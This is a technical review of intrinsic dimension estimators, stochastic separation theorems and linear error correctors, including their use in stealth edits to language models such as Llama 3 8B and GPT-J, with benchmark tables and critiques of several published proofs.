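scikit-dimension's *Release Notes* date the first release to December 2020 and version 0.3 to April 2021. Version 0.3 renamed the `predict` methods to `transform`, so code written for the first release may need changes. The latest version from Bac and colleagues is 0.6.1, released on 5 November 2026. Most downloads are still of older versions. Over the most recent quarter, 0.3.4 made up 72.8% of them and 0.6.1 only 2.4%, although 0.6.1 was available for only part of that time and the counts include automated downloads. Published estimates should therefore state the version as well as the method.

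Binnie and colleagues extended the library for their survey and published their version as a fork (a separate copy of the code). Their additions include GRIDE, which generalises TwoNN to more distant neighbours to reduce the effect of noise, and GeoMLE, which extends the Levina–Bickel method. They also added PH₀, which estimates dimension from how the length of the shortest network connecting all the points grows with sample size. Users of the fork can define a neighbourhood by its radius instead of its number of points.

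### Accuracy on data of known dimension

In their survey, Binnie and colleagues ran tests that were not possible in the 2021 benchmark. They applied 13 estimators to 24 synthetic manifolds with dimensions from 1 to 70, using four sample sizes and drawing 20 samples of each size from every manifold. They tried a range of settings for each estimator. The table shows mean estimates for samples of 5,000 points, using whichever setting came closest to the true dimension.

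| Dataset | True dimension | lPCA | CorrInt | TwoNN | ESS | FisherS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helix | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.5 |
| Curved paraboloid | 9 | 9.0 | 3.0 | 7.4 | 7.9 | 1.3 |
| Sphere | 10 | 10.0 | 9.3 | 9.5 | 10.0 | 11.0 |
| Curved, unevenly sampled (Mbeta) | 10 | 10.0 | 3.9 | 6.7 | 6.3 | 5.3 |
| Gaussian | 20 | 20.0 | 14.2 | 17.4 | 19.8 | 20.0 |
| Cube | 70 | 55.2 | 36.0 | 41.7 | 69.7 | none |

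The results for lPCA overstate its accuracy, because choosing the best setting requires knowing the true dimension. When Binnie and colleagues used the library's default settings in neighbourhoods of 80 points, the seven lPCA rules gave estimates from 1.0 to 20.0 for the 20-dimensional Gaussian. The Fukunaga–Olsen rule correctly gave 20.0, the Kaiser rule gave 8.9, and the "broken stick" rule, which compares the variances with the lengths of the pieces of a randomly broken stick, gave 1.0.

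ESS was the strongest method overall. It needed little tuning, worked with small samples, varied little between samples and stayed accurate in high dimensions. But like every other method tested, it was unreliable on curved manifolds with more than about six dimensions. Binnie and colleagues recommend including it in all future comparisons. This is a problem for the consensus score, because Bac and colleagues had to limit ESS to 20 features.

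FisherS received a good rating only for low variance between samples. On the helix, its estimates had a standard deviation of 0.01 but were wrong by 1.5 dimensions. On three paraboloids with true dimensions of 3, 6 and 9, no setting gave an estimate above 1.4. It returned no estimate for the 70-dimensional cube, whose dimension is above the method's limit for 5,000 points (about 63 at α = 0.6).

The results of FisherS also depended heavily on its settings. With the single setting that worked best across all the manifolds, the estimate fell from 20.0 to 8.9 for the 20-dimensional Gaussian and from 23.6 to 14.4 for a 24-dimensional cube, but stayed at 11.0 for the sphere. The most likely explanation is that this setting leaves out the step that scales every vector to length 1. Omitting that step would lower the estimate for a cube or a Gaussian, whose points lie at different distances from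 the centre, but would not affect a sphere. If so, these low figures are weak evidence against FisherS in its original form. The failure on paraboloids is more serious because it occurred at every setting.

### Noise and curvature

Binnie and colleagues tested noise on 2,500 points from two spheres and from a curved set of rotation matrices. They either added Gaussian noise to every coordinate or turned some points into outliers by multiplying each coordinate by a random number between 3 and 6. Gaussian noise extends in every direction of the ambient space, so it usually raises the estimated dimension. For a 6-dimensional sphere in 11 coordinates, noise with a standard deviation of only 0.01 considerably changed the lPCA and MiND_ML estimates. CorrInt was the most resistant.

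FisherS estimates, by contrast, fell as Gaussian noise increased. Outliers also lowered them sharply, although most other methods tolerated outliers well. This too may result from omitting the scaling step. A vector several times longer than the rest can extend past many shorter ones in their own directions, which makes it inseparable from them. Scaling would make it the same length as the others, so it is worth keeping on when using FisherS on data with outliers.

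Binnie and colleagues tested the effect of curvature on only lPCA and MLE. They estimated the dimension at the lowest point of bowl-shaped surfaces and at the centre of saddle-shaped ones, using 30 neighbourhood sizes from 20 points upwards. MLE's estimate rounded to the correct value of 2 for at least 27 of the 30 sizes on average. lPCA was more sensitive to curvature and did worst on saddles. On a torus, a ring-shaped surface, lPCA gave 3 instead of 2 as neighbourhoods grew large, first on the inner side, where the surface is saddle-shaped. They attribute the difference to lPCA fitting a flat space to each neighbourhood, so that any bend looks like an extra dimension, whereas MLE uses only distances from a single point, which a gentle bend changes very little.

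## Which kind of dimension guarantees separation

The simple rule that ID must be large compared with log M can fail when the data form clusters, because clusters concentrate much of the probability in small regions, and the stochastic separation theorem assumes this doesn't happen. Errors can form clusters too. A pedestrian detector might mistake both road signs and tree trunks for people, and these two kinds of error may lie in different parts of its feature space. A single linear rule makes one flat cut, which may not be able to capture both kinds without also capturing many correct cases.

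### Several correctors for clustered data

In their 2021 paper on few-shot learning, Gorban and colleagues proposed a multi-corrector, which gives each cluster its own linear rule. A dispatcher sends every new case to the rule for the nearest cluster.

They also proved separation theorems in which the number of clusters replaces the number of points. The simplest version treats each cluster as a small ball of radius R. The positions that fail Fisher's test form a ball whose radius is at most 1/(2α) for a single point and at most 1/(2α) + R(1 + 1/α) for a cluster. If the radius for a cluster is below 1, the excluded share of the space still shrinks exponentially with the dimension.

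With α = 0.9 and R = 0.1, the radius grows from 0.56 to 0.77. By their formula, a random cluster in 100 dimensions is then separable from about 92,000 others with 99% probability, however many points each contains. Clusters can also be long in a few directions, provided they are narrow in the rest. But if a cluster's direction depends on its position, separation can fail. For example, a cluster that stretches back to the centre of the data can't be separated even from the centre.

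Gorban and colleagues tested the method on a network they had trained on nine of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. They took 393 internal signals for each image and kept 20 principal components. In the first task, the multi-corrector had to recognise the tenth class, trucks. The version they tested formed clusters from the images of the nine known classes, not from the errors. Performance improved as the number of clusters increased to about 10, then levelled off. Building the 10-cluster version took 1.32 seconds, whereas training the original network had taken about ten hours on the same laptop.

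Keeping more components reduced the advantage of multiple correctors over a single one. With 300 components and 300 clusters, performance dropped sharply because each rule had 300 coefficients to fit from about 170 images.

The second task was to predict the network's errors. The 10-cluster version caught about 70% of them and passed about 70% of the images that the network had classified correctly. The network was right on 73% of its 9,000 test images, so the corrector caught about 1,700 errors but wrongly flagged nearly 2,000 correct answers. Such a corrector is mainly useful for deciding which cases need a second look. *Weakly Supervised Learners for Correction of AI Errors with Provable Performance Guarantees* suggests that its own correctors send doubtful cases to a human expert or another model.

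Gorban and colleagues point out that their theorem for single points guarantees separation from only about 121 points in 20 dimensions, while the multi-corrector worked with tens of thousands. They suggest that separation depends on the number of clusters rather than the number of points. The test is weak evidence for this, because the theorem concerns separation with 99% probability and the multi-corrector was far less accurate.

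### Two overlapping balls

In *Relative Intrinsic Dimensionality Is Intrinsic to Learning* (2023), Sutton, Zhou and colleagues, including Gorban and Tyukin, raised the more basic objection that high dimension is neither necessary nor sufficient for separating two classes.

Their example has two classes, each spread uniformly through a ball of radius 1. The best linear classifier is the flat cut halfway between the centres. If the centres are 0.5 apart, this cut classifies 62.5% of points correctly in one dimension and more than 99% in 100 dimensions. But if they are only 0.02 apart, it classifies about 54% correctly in 100 dimensions, hardly better than guessing. If they are at least 2 apart, the balls do not overlap and the cut is perfect in any dimension.

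Principal component analysis would not reveal the problem, since each ball varies equally in all 100 directions. The example is also consistent with the stochastic separation theorem, which concerns separating one point from a finite sample. This is possible even when two classes almost coincide. But a classifier also has to recognise new members of a class, and this depends on how the two classes lie relative to each other.

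### A dimension defined by separability

Sutton and colleagues therefore defined intrinsic dimension directly from separability. Draw two points x and y independently from the same distribution and choose a centre c. The dimension is the number n for which

P((x−y, y−c) ≥ 0) = 2^−(n+1).

If c is the origin, the inequality becomes (x, y) ≥ (y, y), so Fisher's test with α = 1 fails to separate y from x. Each additional dimension halves the probability of failure.

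A uniform distribution in a d-dimensional ball has n = d. Let the ball have radius 1 and centre c, and let x be a point at distance t from c. The points y that fail the test fill a smaller ball whose diameter runs from c to x. Its radius is t/2, so it occupies (t/2)^d of the large ball's volume. The average of t^d over the large ball is 1/2, so the overall probability of failure is 2^−d × 1/2 = 2^−(d+1).

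Points on the surface of a sphere have infinite dimension under this definition, because no other point extends as far in the direction of y as y itself. FisherS does not distinguish the surface of a sphere from a solid ball.

Sutton and colleagues also object to the whitening step in FisherS. Whitening makes the estimate independent of the units and axes used, but it distorts the data's geometry. It turns a long, thin cloud of points into a round one, which makes the points easier to separate. This objection matters less for a one-shot corrector that also whitens its data, because its rule separates points in the whitened data.

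Their second definition compares two distributions. If y comes from D and x from D′, the relative intrinsic dimension n(D, D′) is given by

P((x−y, y−c) ≥ 0) = 2^−(n(D, D′)+1).

For a corrector, y is a random error from a class Y and x is a random correct case from a class X. When n(Y, X) is high, a rule built from an error rarely flags a correct case.

The value of n depends on the order of the two distributions and on the choice of centre. Suppose the two balls do not overlap and c is the centre of X. A rule built from a point of Y then never applies to a point of X, so n(Y, X) is infinite. In one dimension, a rule built from a point of X applies to points of Y half the time, so n(X, Y) is 0. If c is instead halfway between the balls, the two values are equal.

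### Learning from a few examples

These dimensions limit how well a simple classifier can learn. The classifier takes k examples of Y and, for a new case z, averages the k values of (z−yᵢ, yᵢ−c). It assigns z to Y if the average is zero or more, and to X otherwise.

Let q = 2^−(n(Y, X)+1). Theorem 5 of Sutton and colleagues implies that the probability that the classifier correctly leaves alone a case from X is between (1−q)^k and 1−q^k. If all k values are negative, their average must be negative too, which gives the lower bound. If none is negative, the classifier must make a mistake, which gives the upper bound.

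With one example, the two limits coincide at 1−q. If n(Y, X) = 10, the probability is 1−1/2048, or about 99.95%. With 100 examples, the lower limit falls to about 95%. Corollary 6 in the same paper gives the limits as 1−(1−q)^k and q^k, which would make the probability 1/2048 with one example. This is apparently a mistake, since those expressions are limits on the probability of failure, in reverse order.

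The theorem also covers recognising new members of Y, where high dimension is a disadvantage. With one example, the probability of recognising another is 2^−(n(Y)+1), where n(Y) is the dimension of Y. If n(Y) = 10, the classifier recognises only one new case in 2,048. Lowering the threshold below zero catches more new members of Y but also flags more cases from X. A corrector that should catch similar errors as well as exact repeats therefore needs a high n(Y, X) and a low n(Y). A single dimension estimate for the whole dataset cannot show whether both conditions hold.

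Adding features does not reliably improve separability either. A polynomial feature map adds products of the original coordinates, so a map of degree 5 turns 10 dimensions into 3,003 features. Sutton and colleagues calculated the dimension of data distributed uniformly in a ball after such maps, and found that separability peaks at a certain degree and can fall at higher ones. They left open how to estimate this dimension accurately from a sample.

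### Editing language models

The following year, many of the same researchers applied this kind of dimension to language models. In *Stealth edits to large language models*, Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2024) corrected a model's answer to one prompt at a time. Each edit adds a linear detector for that prompt's internal features and supplies a new output when the detector fires. They asked how often the detector also fires on other prompts.

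The features lie on a sphere, where the 2023 definition can give an infinite value. They therefore added a threshold δ:

n(D, δ) = −1 − log₂ P((x−y, y) ≥ δ).

With the settings they used, δ is about −0.02, and two prompts count as inseparable if the angle between their feature vectors is below about 11.5 degrees. Their theorem states that the probability of an edit firing on a random other prompt is at most

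2^−(n+1)/2,

where the exponent is −(n+1)/2.

In the simplest version, prompts within about 5.7 degrees of the edited one trigger the edit, so any two prompts that trigger it are within about 11.5 degrees of each other. The probability that two random prompts both trigger it is the square of the probability that one does. This square therefore cannot exceed 2^−(n+1), and taking the square root gives the bound.

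Gorban and colleagues tested two transformers, Llama 3 8B and GPT-J, and Mamba 1.4B, which has a different architecture. In one test they put 10,000 edits into a model at once, in an additional block, and at least 99.8% of the edits worked. They counted an answer as an error if it differed from the one in their dataset of factual prompts. The dimensions in the table are calculated from the published bounds, and the last two columns refer to other prompts from the same dataset.

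| Model | Layer | Features per vector | n on Wikipedia text | n on factual prompts | Bound for one edit | Measured false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 17 | 4,096 | 20 | 17 | 0.18% | 0.08% |
| GPT-J | 18 | 4,096 | 17 | 16 | 0.27% | 0.02% |
| Mamba 1.4B | 33 | 2,048 | 21 | 14 | 0.48% | 0.06% |

The measured dimension was far below the number of features in every case. It was low in the early layers and highest about halfway through the models, where edits also worked best. Subtracting the average feature vector before scaling also helps. For layer 18 of GPT-J, the dimension was 16.7 with this step and 13.9 in the feature space of GRACE, an earlier editing method, but the two methods had similar false-alarm rates in practice.

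The bound covers only one edit. Adding up the bounds for 10,000 edits gives a total far above 1, so the theorem guarantees nothing about the whole set. The low rates in the last column are an experimental result.

These dimensions are also not comparable with FisherS estimates. By the sphere formula, points spread uniformly over a sphere in only about 7 dimensions would give the same value of 16.7. The sample size also limits how high these dimensions can go. Sutton and colleagues used 20,000 Wikipedia prompts, and a single inseparable pair among them would give a dimension of about 27.

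Schulte and Rügamer (2026), in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, describe a discrepancy between the theory and practice of estimating dimension inside neural networks. This problem affects the bound on edits less than it would affect a claim about an underlying manifold, because the bound needs only the proportion of inseparable pairs. But that proportion must be measured on prompts like those the model will receive. For Mamba, switching from Wikipedia text to factual prompts lowered the dimension from about 21 to 14 and made the bound about ten times weaker.

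The property that makes a model easy to correct also makes it easier to tamper with. In a follow-up, *Staining and locking computer vision models without retraining*, Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2025) directly changed a few weights to protect model owners. Their methods mark a model so that its owner can identify it, or make it unusable without a key. The methods come with computable bounds on false positives.

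### Correction and robustness

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly to make a classifier get it wrong. In the conclusions of their 2021 paper on scikit-dimension, Bac and colleagues cite a result that, under certain assumptions, a classifier can resist such examples only if the intrinsic dimension (ID) of its decision variables is small enough. They add that error correction can benefit from high dimension. They conclude that developers need to control the ID of a model's internal features, but do not say what value would suit both purposes.

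In their few-shot paper, Gorban and colleagues give a geometric reason for the conflict. They represent two patterns as compact sets in an infinite-dimensional space. Such sets can be large in some directions but must be very thin in almost all others. They prove that almost any shift of one set, however small, makes the two linearly separable, even if they overlapped. A tiny change can therefore move a pattern to the other side of a linear boundary. The theorem describes the infinite-dimensional limit and gives no threshold for a real network with a few thousand features.

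The conflict may be partly avoidable, because the two requirements need not apply to the same variables. The robustness result concerns the variables the classifier uses for its decisions, but a corrector can also use inputs and other internal signals. A system might therefore keep its decision variables low-dimensional and give its corrector a richer set of features. Bac and colleagues did not test such a design.

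### Low-dimensional classes in a high-dimensional space

Zhang (2026) argues in *Stochastic Separability of Embedding Manifolds* that two classes separate well when each has a low intrinsic dimension but the surrounding space has many dimensions. Images of one kind of object vary in a limited number of ways, such as pose, so he expects their features to lie near a low-dimensional manifold.

His theorem assumes that the features within each class are independent, that the two classes have different means, and that each class's variance, summed over all features, stays below a fixed limit as features are added. It also assumes that the projection direction w is "non-singular", meaning that the two class means differ when projected onto w. He concludes that, with enough features, projecting onto w puts a random point of one class on the correct side of a random point of the other with probability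 close to 1.

Zhang's proof eventually fails for a random direction w as the number of features, here n, grows. The variance of each class along w shrinks on average in proportion to 1/n, but so does the squared distance between the projected means if the original distance stays the same. The projected classes become narrower and move closer together at the same rate, so adding features gives no advantage. The proof treats half the projected distance as a fixed number and requires its square to exceed roughly 1/√n. When w is random, that square is proportional to 1/n and eventually becomes too small.

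A simple case contradicts the theorem as he states it. Suppose the first feature is normally distributed with variance 1 in both classes, the two class means differ by 1, and every other feature has the same constant value in both classes. All the conditions hold, and any w that gives some weight to the first feature is non-singular. Yet a random pair of points falls in the correct order only 76% of the time, however many features there are.

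Zhang recognises that random directions are nearly at right angles to the line between the means, and recommends starting from that line and adding some randomness. This preserves much more of the distance between the classes, but the variance along the line need not shrink as features are added. In the same example, the line between the means is the first feature, so the result is still 76%.

The condition on total variance also limits the size of a class, not its dimension. A class with n independent features, each with variance 1/n, has a total variance of 1 and varies equally in all n directions. Its variance along the line between the means is only 1/n, so two such classes a fixed distance apart separate better as n grows. The theorem's conclusion therefore holds along the recommended line even though the classes are high-dimensional.

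Separation in these cases depends on the distance between the classes compared with their spread along the direction of the cut, as with the two balls. Zhang also advises developers to minimise the dimension of each class when training a model's features. The 2023 bound on recognising new members of a class better supports that advice, since a low n(Y) makes it easier to generalise from a few examples.
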